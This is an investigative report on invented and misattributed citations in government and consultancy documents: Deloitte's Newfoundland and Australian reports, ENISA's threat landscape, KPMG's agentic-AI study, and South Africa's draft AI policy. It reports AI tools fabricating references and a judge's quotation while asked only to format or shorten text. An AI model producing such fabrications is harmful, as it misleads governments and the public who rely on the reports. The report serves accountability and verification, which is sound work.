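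In the same statement, which appears in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte said that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The disclosure is unusually specific, but Deloitte made it six months after publication and only in answer to a journalist. It suggests that someone wrote the claims first and then asked a model for sources, which is one of the riskier ways to use a model. Chris Bruce, a resident who filed a complaint about the report, called this "a very backwards way to do research", because the literature review should come before the conclusions.

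The department told Deloitte to confirm that its own citations were accurate, whereas the education department had given that job to an outside firm. Deloitte acknowledged that the four citations were incorrect and promised to review the rest, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. Emails that came to light in 2026 showed that Deloitte had also helped write the government's response to The Independent's investigation, as Brake (2026) reported in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*. The department's early assurances are so not independent evidence that the rest of the plan was sound.

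Bruce had sent his complaint to the province's professional body for accountants. It decided to investigate, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*, but in August 2026 it said that it could not investigate Deloitte over the AI use.

After the first case was exposed but before the second, The Independent asked the premier's office whether it would review its policies on AI, and a spokesperson said it was "not prioritizing" a review. The office asked for new guidelines only after the second case. If the province had checked the references in other recent reports in September, it could have found Deloitte's errors two months earlier.

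### ENISA's dead links

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes an annual survey of cyberattacks called the Threat Landscape. Christian Dietrich and other researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious of two ENISA reports from October and November 2025 because many passages seemed inconclusive. They checked the links in the footnotes and found that many did not work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to Der Spiegel figures cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. That report was almost certainly the Threat Landscape, since hatr, a reporter who spoke to the researchers, wrote that a similar share of its links, about 5%, led to an error page.

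A dead link may once have led to a real source, because organisations often move or delete pages. The Washington Post found at least 21 dead links among the MAHA report's 522 footnotes, a share similar to ENISA's. But ENISA's report was only months old and mostly cited recent web pages, so its links had had little time to break. The researchers also noticed details that a moved page would not explain. For example, one link to a Microsoft page contained "APT29", a common name for a group of Russian hackers. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and follows its own naming system strictly, so it is unlikely to have used the other name in a web address.

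Most footnotes in Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, give only a web address, without an author or title. A reader who clicks on a false address sees at once that it fails, but cannot search by author or title to find out whether the source exists. The 26 faulty footnotes may therefore include garbled addresses of real pages as well as addresses of pages that never existed.

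Many experts saw this report before publication. Eight ENISA employees and a unit of the EU's foreign service are named as authors, and they thank networks of national officials and incident-response teams for "feedback and validation". These reviewers probably compared the description of attacks with what they had seen in their own countries, which requires expertise but no clicking on footnotes. Heise online quoted Dietrich as saying that a single click would have been enough to find the problem. Software can also test all 492 links in a few minutes.

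ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed "human errors" and said that it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". The White House had a similar explanation, "formatting issues", but ENISA's could be true as well as convenient, since a model can change a web address while tidying a footnote. It is unclear whether the model garbled correct links or supplied new ones, but checking the authors' earlier drafts would show which.

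The corrected report ends with a change log that lists "References edited" twice, in December 2025 and January 2026. The log gives neither the number of references edited nor the reason, and a reader cannot tell from it which claims lost their original source. The first edit came before the press coverage in January. In April 2026 ENISA adopted a policy that requires a human to verify the references and footnotes in every public report, according to ENISA (2026).

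### KPMG's 45 citations

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* (October 2025) at its own expense, as part of a long-running study of how companies treat their customers. It is not an official report, but governments hire KPMG and similar firms for advice, and it is the only one of these documents for which an outside reader published a verdict on every citation.

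That reader was GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* explains the method. GPTZero ran the 45 citations through its own tool, and an in-house expert then looked for the real page behind each one. KPMG's citations usually give only a title, a publisher and a year, so this took some guesswork. The final verdicts were:

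| Verdict | Citations | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | The title matches a real page |
| Unsure | 12 | A real page fits, but the title is wrong |
| Hallucination | 16 | A real page fits, but the title and the author or date are wrong |
| Unable to determine | 12 | Too little detail to identify a page |

GPTZero counted only the first five as accurate, but according to its own notes, two of those have the wrong year and another has the wrong author.

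GPTZero uses "hallucination" more broadly than most readers would. It found a likely real source for each of the 16 citations it gave that label, so they are misattributed rather than invented. Citation 10, for example, lists the health company Doctolib as the author of "Enhancing Healthcare Navigation Through AI", but the page GPTZero matched to it is titled "How Doctolib uses AI to empower healthcare practitioners". A consultant who jots down a rough description of a web page could make the same error. GPTZero argues that a person would not paraphrase titles so consistently or mistake an article's subject for its author. This is a reasonable argument about the list as a whole, but it doesn't show where any one citation came from.

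GPTZero found stronger evidence when it checked whether the sources supported KPMG's claims. Of the 33 citations with an identifiable source, 12 supported the claim, 7 supported it in part and 14 did not support it. KPMG wrote that the East Japan Railway Company used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but the source was a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. In another case, the "agents" in the source were human employees.

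The two checks often gave different results. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero called hallucinations lead to a page that fully supports KPMG's claim, but only one of the five that passed the existence check does. A reviewer who checked only that each title exists would have approved the citation for KPMG's claim that the Swiss bank UBS "integrates AI agents" across investment advice, risk management and compliance. UBS told the Financial Times that KPMG's assertions were "factually incorrect".

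GPTZero has an interest in finding faults, and its article ends with an invitation to try its product. The company claims its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but concedes that it raises more false alarms because it flags anything it can't verify online. Its AI detector also rated several of KPMG's case studies as probably machine-written, but that is weak evidence because the company sells the detector. Its citation verdicts are more trustworthy because GPTZero printed each one with its reason and usually the matching page, so KPMG or anyone else could dispute it.

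The Financial Times also confirmed several errors with the organisations concerned, in a June 2026 article that Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of its services "not accurate", and Transport for London called the claim about its services "misleading". A spokesperson for Greater Manchester's health service said that KPMG's claim did not really match the press release behind it, which was about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

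KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated, and said it expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content". It had published the report in several national versions, mostly identical except for the foreword and contact details. Each national firm that added a foreword could also have stopped the report, and these firms knew the companies in their own countries. By the time KPMG withdrew it, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it too.

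### Comparing the counts

The shares of faulty references differ enormously, but so do the faults that each reader counted:

| Document | Counted by | Faulty references | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | NOTUS | 7 of 522 (1.3%) | The work does not exist |
| Education Accord | CBC/Radio-Canada | At least 15 of 450 (3.3%) | The work does not exist |
| Health workforce plan | The Independent | At least 4, total unknown | The work does not exist or cannot be found |
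| ENISA report | Westfälische Hochschule | 26 of 492 (5.3%) | The footnote is wrong, usually a failed link |
| KPMG study | GPTZero | 28 of 45 (62%) | The title, author or date does not match the likely source |

KPMG's share of citations counted as faulty is almost fifty times that of the MAHA report, but most of KPMG's faulty citations lead to a real page, while the MAHA commission described the results of studies that nobody had carried out. GPTZero's total for KPMG might have been zero if it had counted only works that certainly do not exist, and NOTUS's total for the MAHA report would have been several times higher if it had included every wrong author, broken link and misread study.

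Some readers also checked the references more thoroughly than others. The counts for the two Newfoundland reports are minimums. A journalist needs to confirm only a handful of invented articles to have a story, and confirming each one can mean tracking down a retired professor. Only GPTZero systematically checked whether the sources supported the claims, so the other documents may contain many undetected references that don't.

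### Faults older than chatbots

References that don't support the text were common before chatbots, even in peer-reviewed journals. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources cited for them. About 25% of the statements misreported the source in some way, and about 12% contained a major error. KPMG's 14 out of 33 is much worse than the medical average, but it comes from one report that GPTZero picked because its citations looked bad.

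Authors have also long copied references from each other without opening the source. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) studied misprints that recur in scientific reference lists. Two authors are unlikely to make the same odd mistake in a page number independently, so a repeated misprint suggests copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated from these repeats that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

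Citations to works that don't exist have a precedent. Harzing (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, described an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" that had collected nearly 400 citations although nobody wrote it. The publisher Elsevier had made it up as a formatting example, and many authors apparently left it in their manuscripts. *Schoolyard Games* may have reached the Education Accord in the same way.

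The phantom article was a single invention that hundreds of people copied, and anyone who searched for the title could trace it to its origin. In the MAHA report and the Deloitte plan, each false reference is a separate invention attached to real researchers who work on the subject, and a search for its title usually finds only the report itself. Before chatbots, a drafter who wanted four such references would have had to make them up deliberately, at some risk to their career. Now a drafter can publish them without intending to deceive anyone or even knowing that they are false. Memorial University's *HSS Highlights* (2025) quoted Josh Lepawsky, a geographer at the university, making a similar distinction about the accord: "Errors happen. Made-up citations are a totally different thing."

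Invented references also tend to fit their claims unusually well. People who cite carelessly usually choose a real work on roughly the right topic, and an alert reader may notice from the title that it covers the wrong country or age group. A model can write a title to match the claim. Deloitte cited an article on "the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment" for its claim that local recruitment is cost-effective, and one on "respiratory therapist workload and stress levels" for its claim about the workload and stress of respiratory therapists. A supervisor who skims the reference list for relevance is more likely to query a real but imperfect source than an invented one.

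The objection that bad footnotes are nothing new therefore holds for most of the citations on KPMG's list, taken individually, and for the references in every report that exist but merely fail to support the claims they are cited for. It does not hold for the articles credited to MacLeod and Tomblin Murphy. ENISA's links could belong to either group.

### Invented references in research papers

Academic publishing has the same problem, although its reviewers are supposed to know the literature. GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them (about 1.3%), according to Fortune (2026). Three or more reviewers had read each paper. The affected papers contained more than one invented citation on average, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to check all the others. GPTZero was again advertising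 its own product, and its broad definition of an invented citation may have raised the count.

*GhostCite* tested how often models invent citations and also counted invented citations in published work. The count covered 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found at least one invalid or invented citation in 604 papers, about 1% of the total, with an 81% increase in 2025 alone. Two counts using different tools thus put the share of affected papers at about 1%. Both cover computer science, where authors took up chatbots early, and the share in other fields may be quite different.

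Some single papers are far worse. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* notes that a librarian had found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature paper did not exist. The editorial in that headline shows another kind of harm. It paraphrases a real article by a researcher named Baak but credits the ideas to an invented paper by someone named Cantwell, which denies Baak the credit. Journal editors wrote the editorial, and their work includes judging whether other authors' manuscripts are fit to publish.

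These figures can't be transferred to government reports. A share of papers with at least one false citation is a different quantity from the share of false citations within one report, and a report with 450 references has many more chances to contain one than a conference paper with 40. If each reference had the same small risk of being false, say 1 in 4,000, about 1% of the papers and 11% of the reports would be affected. (The risk is made up for illustration.)

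### Why there is no overall rate for official reports

The counts above don't give an overall rate, because none of them checked every reference in a random sample of official reports by the same standard. Dietrich's group checked references after noticing odd passages. GPTZero used an automated search to find reports with suspicious citations and then investigated those reports, so a high error rate in its cases is partly a result of how it chose them. NOTUS picked a report already at the centre of a political fight.

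The known cases also overrepresent documents that are easy to check. ENISA gave web addresses, and Deloitte and the MAHA commission named living researchers who answered emails. Outside readers can't look up internal studies or "departmental analysis", and a report with no references can't be caught this way even if a chatbot wrote all of it. Governments also publish many reports that no journalist opens.

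The published cases are probably worse than a typical report, because outsiders had a reason to investigate them, but there are probably more cases than those published. Newfoundland and Labrador has about half a million people, and readers found invented references in two of its major reports in under three months. Either its departments and contractors were unusually careless, or the first discovery made local reporters look harder than reporters elsewhere. Checking another province's reports in the same way would help determine which explanation is right.

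## Deloitte Australia: what the released letters show

The people who checked the MAHA, ENISA and KPMG reports had to work mainly from the published text. For a report that Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department, letters between the firm and the government are also available. The Department of Finance (2025) and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR, 2025) released them under freedom-of-information law, with most names blacked out. The letters describe how Deloitte used AI and contain two assurances from the firm that turned out to be wrong.

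### A review of automated penalties

Australians on unemployment payments have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) is the system of rules and software that penalises people who don't, for instance by suspending their payments. Much of it runs automatically, so a software fault can stop someone's payments without any official deciding to stop them.

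The framework had many such faults. DEWR apologised at a Senate hearing for systems that had wrongly penalised hundreds of jobseekers over several years, according to *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts*. It had repaid A$1.2 million to almost 1,300 people. Natalie James, the department's secretary and most senior official, was no longer satisfied that some of the programs operated lawfully. But she declined to suspend the framework because the law required her to keep administering it.

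The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to check independently whether the system worked as intended. The same day, it emailed reading material for the review, including a list of the framework's known bugs (DEWR, 2024). Deloitte had to compare the computer code with the legislation and official policy, then write a short Statement of Assurance and a longer Final Report with options for improvement. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

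Brookes reports in *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe* that the Senate ordered the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, to hand over the review. Its central question was whether software applied the law correctly, so readers had reason to expect the report to describe the law accurately.

These are the main dates in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Date of Deloitte's Statement of Assurance |
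| 1 July | DEWR sends Deloitte a list of formatting problems in the draft Final Report |
| 4 July | Date of the Final Report |
| 22 August | A journalist asks about four cited works, and Deloitte offers DEWR replacements the same evening |
| 27 August | The journalist asks about a quotation from a court case |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that its staff used AI on the citations |
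| 8 September | DEWR writes that Deloitte never told it this, and asks for the last instalment of the fee back |
| 26 September | Deloitte delivers corrected versions of both documents |
| 14 October | Deloitte's chief executive apologises |

### "The world's best kept secret"

According to *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors* (Karp, 2025), Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed an odd reference while messaging a friend about the new report. It was to a book called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State: A Study of Centrelink*, supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his own university. Centrelink is the agency that pays welfare benefits.

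Rudge found the title suspiciously specific and said he would have studied the book if it existed. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that either AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". The subject was also outside the field of Burton Crawford, who works on public and constitutional law.

He recognised the fault because he knew both the subject and the author. A DEWR official who had never heard of Burton Crawford would have had less reason to doubt the title, because it fits the report's subject. The official could still have searched for the title in a library catalogue.

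Rudge then listed about 20 errors, according to Above the Law, and alerted the Australian Financial Review, a business newspaper. Burton Crawford confirmed to the newspaper that she had written neither of the two books Deloitte credited to her. She had published blog posts with similar titles, and in 2017 she published a book, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

### Two uses of AI

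Deloitte used AI for two different purposes on this project, and much of the later confusion came from mixing them up. Deloitte described both in its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance.

After an internal assessment, DEWR approved Deloitte's proposal to use a ChatGPT-based set of tools to analyse the framework's code. The proposal covered the process, the risks and how to reduce them. DEWR held the licence for the tools and hosted them on its own cloud account.

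Deloitte staff used AI a second time just before the firm issued the documents. They used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". They gave the tools the full source list and the draft citations, with an instruction to complete and format the citations in line with a style guide. They also used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*. DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, later wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

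MyAssist ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deloitte did not say in its letter which one its staff chose. Walters and Wilder had found GPT-3.5 especially prone to inventing references, although Deloitte's staff gave their tools a source list, which should have produced better results.

Deloitte wrote that its staff had training in responsible AI use, including the importance of reviewing all output against source materials. Staff did review the output, and this "corrected some errors", but "not all were identified". A review against the source list should have caught the invented book, because a correct list would not have included it. Either the reviewers did not compare the output with the list, or the list was already wrong.

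Six weeks later, the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The September letter had instead presented the review as following the firm's training and policies but failing to catch everything. Gorton did not identify the stage of the review that staff skipped.

In the corrected report, Deloitte discloses using AI only for the code analysis. The methodology section now mentions a tool chain based on GPT-4o, licensed and hosted by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). Deloitte told DEWR that it had added this passage to record the "agreed use" of AI. Neither the passage nor the firm's covering letter mentions the use of AI on the citations, which caused the false references.

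Readers understandably drew the wrong conclusion from the new methodology section, because disclosing AI use for one task can mislead them about the others. Rudge called the section a "confession", according to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. He was right that AI had caused the errors, but the tool named in the section was not the one that caused them, and DEWR had known about it from the start.

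### Four references and their replacements

The journalist's first enquiry was about four works. Deloitte sent DEWR replacements for all four at 8:35 that evening, about seven hours after DEWR had passed on the questions. The replacements can be used to test the firm's explanation. If the AI tools had merely garbled a correct source list, each false reference should share several details with the real work it was based on.

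| First version | Replacement | Details in common |
|---|---|---|
| Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, 2021 | A chapter on law and machines by Burton Crawford and two others, 2021 | One author, publisher, year |
| Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, 2021 | *Interpreting Executive Power*, edited by Janina Boughey and Burton Crawford, 2020 | One name, publisher |
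| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour", 2012 | An article by Adams on the office of Australia's information commissioner, 2014 | Author |
| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State", 2024 | Carney, "Automation and conditionality", 2024 | Author, journal, volume, issue, year |

The Carney reference fits Deloitte's explanation well. It is misattributed, with only the title wrong, and a model filling gaps in a real entry could easily have made that error.

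The replacement for the Adams reference has a different title, journal, year and subject. Deloitte introduced it with "Cf", which lawyers use to tell readers to compare a source with the text, and added a second article, by two British scholars of regulation, to the same footnote. It looks more as if Deloitte searched for something by Adams that would be acceptable than as if it recovered a source someone had used.

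The Final Report cites the Centrelink book in six footnotes, each with page numbers, ranging from 45 to 125. Deloitte replaced all six citations with references to the same chapter. A chapter that included all those pages would be at least 81 pages long, so the page numbers almost certainly did not come from that chapter. The new references have no page numbers, so readers have to search the chapter for any supporting passages.

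DEWR and Deloitte matched one of these references to different works. In a table that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released separately, an official wrote that the "correct title" of the second Burton Crawford book was *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Deloitte replaced it in the same footnote with *Interpreting Executive Power*. At least one of them, and perhaps both, was guessing what the invented title stood for.

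Burton Crawford was also unconvinced by Deloitte's list, saying the new sources supported the claims "only in a very general way", according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025). Boughey, who co-wrote or co-edited the replacements, found that they did not support one citation and might loosely support two others. She thought the report's statements did not come from reading her work.

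None of the released letters includes Deloitte's source list, draft citations or prompts, which would show how much the tools invented. The replacement references suggest that "complete and format" involved more than tidying. For some footnotes, the drafters may have had little more than an author's name.

### Carney's argument

The journalist had another objection to the Carney footnote. Deloitte cited the article to support a recommendation to build the new system from modules, separate parts that programmers can change independently. But in the article, Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning benefits that depend on too many rigid requirements.

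Deloitte replied in its letter of 22 August that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and the objection "misguided". It wrote that Carney worries about inflexible systems that treat everyone alike, whereas modular software could allow human judgement in complicated cases.

Deloitte's argument for modular software may be good. The letter explains why the recommendation is compatible with Carney's concerns, but it does not point to a passage where Carney recommends modules. If there is no such passage, the corrected footnote cites a source that does not support the recommendation.

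### The Amato summary

Deloitte assured DEWR on 22 August that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the journalist asked about a passage in the body of the report.

The passage summarised a leading case on robodebt, a scheme in which the government used averaged income figures to claim debts from welfare recipients. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The case ended in November 2019 with consent orders, which are court orders that both sides have agreed to.

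Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as writing, in paragraphs 25 and 26, that the "burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt exists. The judge's name is Jennifer Davies, and the orders contain no such words and no paragraph 25 or 26. Another quotation was real, but Deloitte cited paragraph 30 instead of paragraph 9. In three places, Deloitte also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

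Rudge thought this much worse than the false book citations. He told the Australian Financial Review that citing a judge wrongly meant misstating the law in advice to the government. He also objected that the report treated *Amato* as a case a judge had decided after argument. The orders were short and made by consent, as anyone who opened them would have seen.

According to Deloitte, staff had given the AI tool a "prepared summary" and asked for a shorter one. Either the model added the quotation, or the prepared summary already contained it and nobody compared that summary with the orders. Deloitte does not explain in its letter who or what prepared the first summary. A reviewer who knew the model had only been asked to shorten a text might have checked the result less carefully, assuming that shortening could not introduce false material.

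The quoted sentence sounds like something a judge in a robodebt case might have written, which helps explain why reviewers missed it. Checking that the cited case existed would have caught the wrong case number but not the quotation.

In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte acknowledged that the summary on page 58 "contained errors" and said it had revised the summary. Tadros and Karp found that the new version no longer included the quotation or the judge's misspelled name.

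### What the department checked

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. On 1 July, one of its assistant directors sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues", which the department later released. Nine were about broken links, mostly caused by a stray space in the web address, and three were about page numbers.

So somebody at DEWR had clicked on links, which ENISA's reviewers apparently had not done. But the invented books and articles had no links, so a check for broken links would have missed them. The four works the journalist asked about were all false references of this kind.

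The timetable left little time for further comments. DEWR had until the end of 2 July to send comments, Deloitte was to address them and remove the "draft" watermark on 3 July, and the report was due on 4 July. The word "initial" leaves open the possibility that DEWR sent more comments on 2 July. DEWR also had an earlier chance to notice the invented Centrelink book, which is cited in the second footnote of what appears to be the Statement of Assurance, dated 18 June.

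After the press enquiry, DEWR went through both documents line by line. Officials recorded each reference in a table, marked it "Accurate" or "Review required", and noted what they had found. In the Final Report, they marked about a third of roughly 140 entries for review, and they could not find the source for about 20. The list includes several false references that the journalist had not asked about in August:

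- An article on software planning by the Swedish researcher Björn Regnell, which officials could not locate. Tadros and Karp reported that it did not exist.
- A speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". Officials found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.
- An accounting article by "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles". The real authors are Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles.
- Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act. Officials found no such sections.

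The last of these is remarkable in a review of whether software followed that very Act, and DEWR administers the penalties under it.

Many of the other entries were for trivial problems. Officials marked a risk management policy for review because it had a later update, and a newspaper article because its date was wrong. "A third of the references" is therefore a poor measure of how many were false.

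The check was also inconsistent. Both documents cite the same 2025 amendment to social security law in a footnote. Officials marked the citation accurate in one document and could not find the details in the other. They caught the wrong number on a Commonwealth Ombudsman report three times and missed it twice. They also passed an article by Carney in both documents, although Deloitte had named a different journal in each. Checking around 200 references is dull work, and a second checker would probably have caught some of these slips.

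The officials also passed a web address that ends in "dewr.gov.au+2", repeated several times. A second address, which they marked as broken, ends in "digital.gov.au+10". These endings look like the shortened source labels that ChatGPT displays beside its search results, copied along with the text. If so, the tool searched the web for at least two of the citations and did not just format a finished list.

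Despite its faults, the table shows that ordinary officials with a search engine could find most of the invented references. The notes cover names, dates, titles and links but rarely what a source says, so the table doesn't show whether the remaining sources support the report.

### What Deloitte told DEWR

Deloitte and DEWR disagreed about whether the firm had already told the department what caused the errors. Deloitte wrote to Finance on 2 September that "DEWR was advised of the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw replied in a letter dated 8 September and sent the next morning. She wrote that Deloitte staff had apologised at once and described the problem as "poorly transcribed citations and references", but had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement to Finance in writing.

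The documents from August support her. In its letter of 22 August, Deloitte acknowledged errors in the footnotes but did not mention AI. In a press statement drafted that afternoon, the firm blamed "a few titles" that did not match their sources, and again did not mention AI. Someone could have mentioned it by telephone, but Deloitte later clarified that it had not initially told DEWR about the AI use, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reached the same conclusion from the correspondence.

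Deloitte may not have known the cause of the errors on 22 August. It had only received the questions that day, and in its September letter it mentioned a "further investigation" that confirmed the role of AI. That would excuse it for not giving the cause in the first letter, but not for its assurance that day that the errors were confined to the footnotes, which it could not have known before checking the rest of the report.

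Deloitte had also sent DEWR its draft press statement "for your approval". The department declined 15 minutes later, saying that the statement rested on the firm's own assertions. This was sensible, because by approving the wording DEWR would have vouched for an explanation that it could not check and that proved to be wrong.

DEWR was less open with the public than it wanted Deloitte to be with Finance. Rishniw's letter shows that the department knew by 8 September that AI had probably contributed to the errors. Almost a month later, when Tadros and Karp asked whether DEWR thought AI was responsible, its spokesman declined to answer. A source also told the reporters that Deloitte's internal review blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI, the opposite of what Deloitte had told Finance in writing a month earlier.

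Rishniw had asked for a statement that DEWR could publish beside the corrected report, explaining the corrections and how Deloitte had verified the references. Deloitte's reply of 26 September, which it marked confidential, lists the kinds of change it made in three short points. Deloitte said the checking was part of a "comprehensive independent review" under its own chief risk officer, but did not explain how it had verified the references. It also sent DEWR copies with every change marked, under the heading "Not for distribution", while the public received a version without the changes marked.

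### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte said throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings. DEWR agreed that "the substance of the independent review is retained" and that no recommendation had changed.

Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done "the core analysis". But according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, he also hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

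His second answer is better supported. Deloitte found "system defects", poor documentation and a lack of "traceability" between the framework's rules and the legislation, as summarised in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. These findings came from the code, interviews and internal documents, which the footnotes cite by file number. None of the findings depends on Burton Crawford or Adams. DEWR had admitted serious faults before it received the report, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful.

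Rudge's first objection identifies a real uncertainty, because an AI tool helped to analyse the code and people outside DEWR and Deloitte cannot repeat that analysis. DEWR's approval of the tool shows that its use was authorised, but not that its results were right. Deloitte's failure to catch citation errors is a reason to ask how carefully it reviewed the tool's output on the code, but it is not evidence of any particular mistake in that output.

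The legal and theoretical passages, which describe what fair administration requires, are weaker because most of the false references were attached to them. Deloitte deleted more than a dozen false references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list. Academics who read the new version complained about irrelevant citations and "gobbledegook", according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025). As with the MAHA report, the people making corrections kept the text and looked for sources to support it.

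A report can therefore lose much of its value as assurance even when none of its findings change. DEWR already knew its system had faults. It had paid an independent firm to confirm this in a report that ministers, senators and jobseekers could rely on, and Rishniw warned Deloitte that the errors put the report's credibility at risk.

### The refund and the Senate

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. She argued that, under the contract, this payment was for a Final Report of professional quality, which the department had not received. Deloitte agreed.

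The refund was about 22% of the fee. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) converts the contract price of A$439,000 to US$289,000, and at the same rate the refund comes to about US$64,000. Some accounts give the refund as US$290,000, which is the value of the whole contract. The payment schedule determined the refund, so the amount does not show how much of the report DEWR considered worthless.

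On 8 October, senators questioned the Department of Finance about the refund. Its officials said they had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte had argued in its September letter that the episode could not have a serious adverse effect and so was not a "Significant Event" under its agreement to supply the government.

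The next day DEWR appeared before another committee, the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee. Its *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the Deloitte review and AI use by the department's other consultants among the topics. James told the senators that Deloitte had not apologised. On 3 December she corrected this, saying the firm had apologised on 22 August, but only for "inconvenience". Rishniw's letter, written a month before the first hearing, had recorded an apology from Deloitte's staff. Gorton apologised in full five days after James gave evidence.

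The December hearing revealed more about the consequences than about the review chain. James believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI output, but did not know how many. An unnamed source told the Australian Financial Review that the partner responsible was "retiring" from the firm. The Greens senator Barbara Pocock, who also raised Deloitte's report for a Canadian province, said that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. Parliament of Australia's *DEWR PDF QoN Index* lists senators' questions, including one about who at DEWR signed off on Deloitte's contract. Knowing who accepted the finished report would better explain how the errors reached the public, but the released letters do not identify that official.

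Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. In a letter of 27 October, it asked Deloitte whether the people who investigated the report were independent of those who wrote it, and how the firm knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". Officials told the December hearing that they could seek more money if Finance found a breach of the supplier code of conduct. A year after that letter, Western Australia was seeking a refund from Deloitte for an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026).

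## South Africa's AI policy: what officials told Parliament

A South African minister and his most senior official had to explain to a parliamentary committee why the government's draft policy on artificial intelligence contained invented references. The minister withdrew the draft 16 days after publishing it. Almost everything known about how the references got into it comes from what officials said at that hearing and in interviews. They described steps that nobody could have worked out from the published text, but they also had an interest in who was blamed.

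### The approvals

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a policy framework in August 2024. McCrindle reports in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that the framework received 32 submissions, including some from Microsoft and Huawei. The law firm Fasken explained in *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) that the draft policy grew out of the framework and these submissions. The department proposed seven new institutions, including an AI ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI.

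| Date | Step | What the approval mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| By 24 February 2026 | Certification under the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System | The policy's likely costs, benefits and risks |
| By 24 February 2026 | Agreement of the directors-general, the top officials of each department, in all five clusters | Conflicts with other departments' work |
| 25 March and 1 April 2026 | Cabinet approval for public comment | The government's position |
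| 10 April 2026 | Publication by the minister in the Government Gazette | Release to the public |

A cluster is a group of departments that work on related matters. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, saw the first two steps as a sign that the draft had broad support across departments and was ready for public scrutiny. The firm was probably right about the support, but officials can take both steps without opening the cited sources.

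Members of Parliament's communications committee also pressed the department to hurry. At a briefing on 24 February, they asked whether it could finish the policy before the 2027/28 financial year (Mzekandaba, *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*, 2026). A deputy director-general promised to try. The committee later asked how the invented references had got through.

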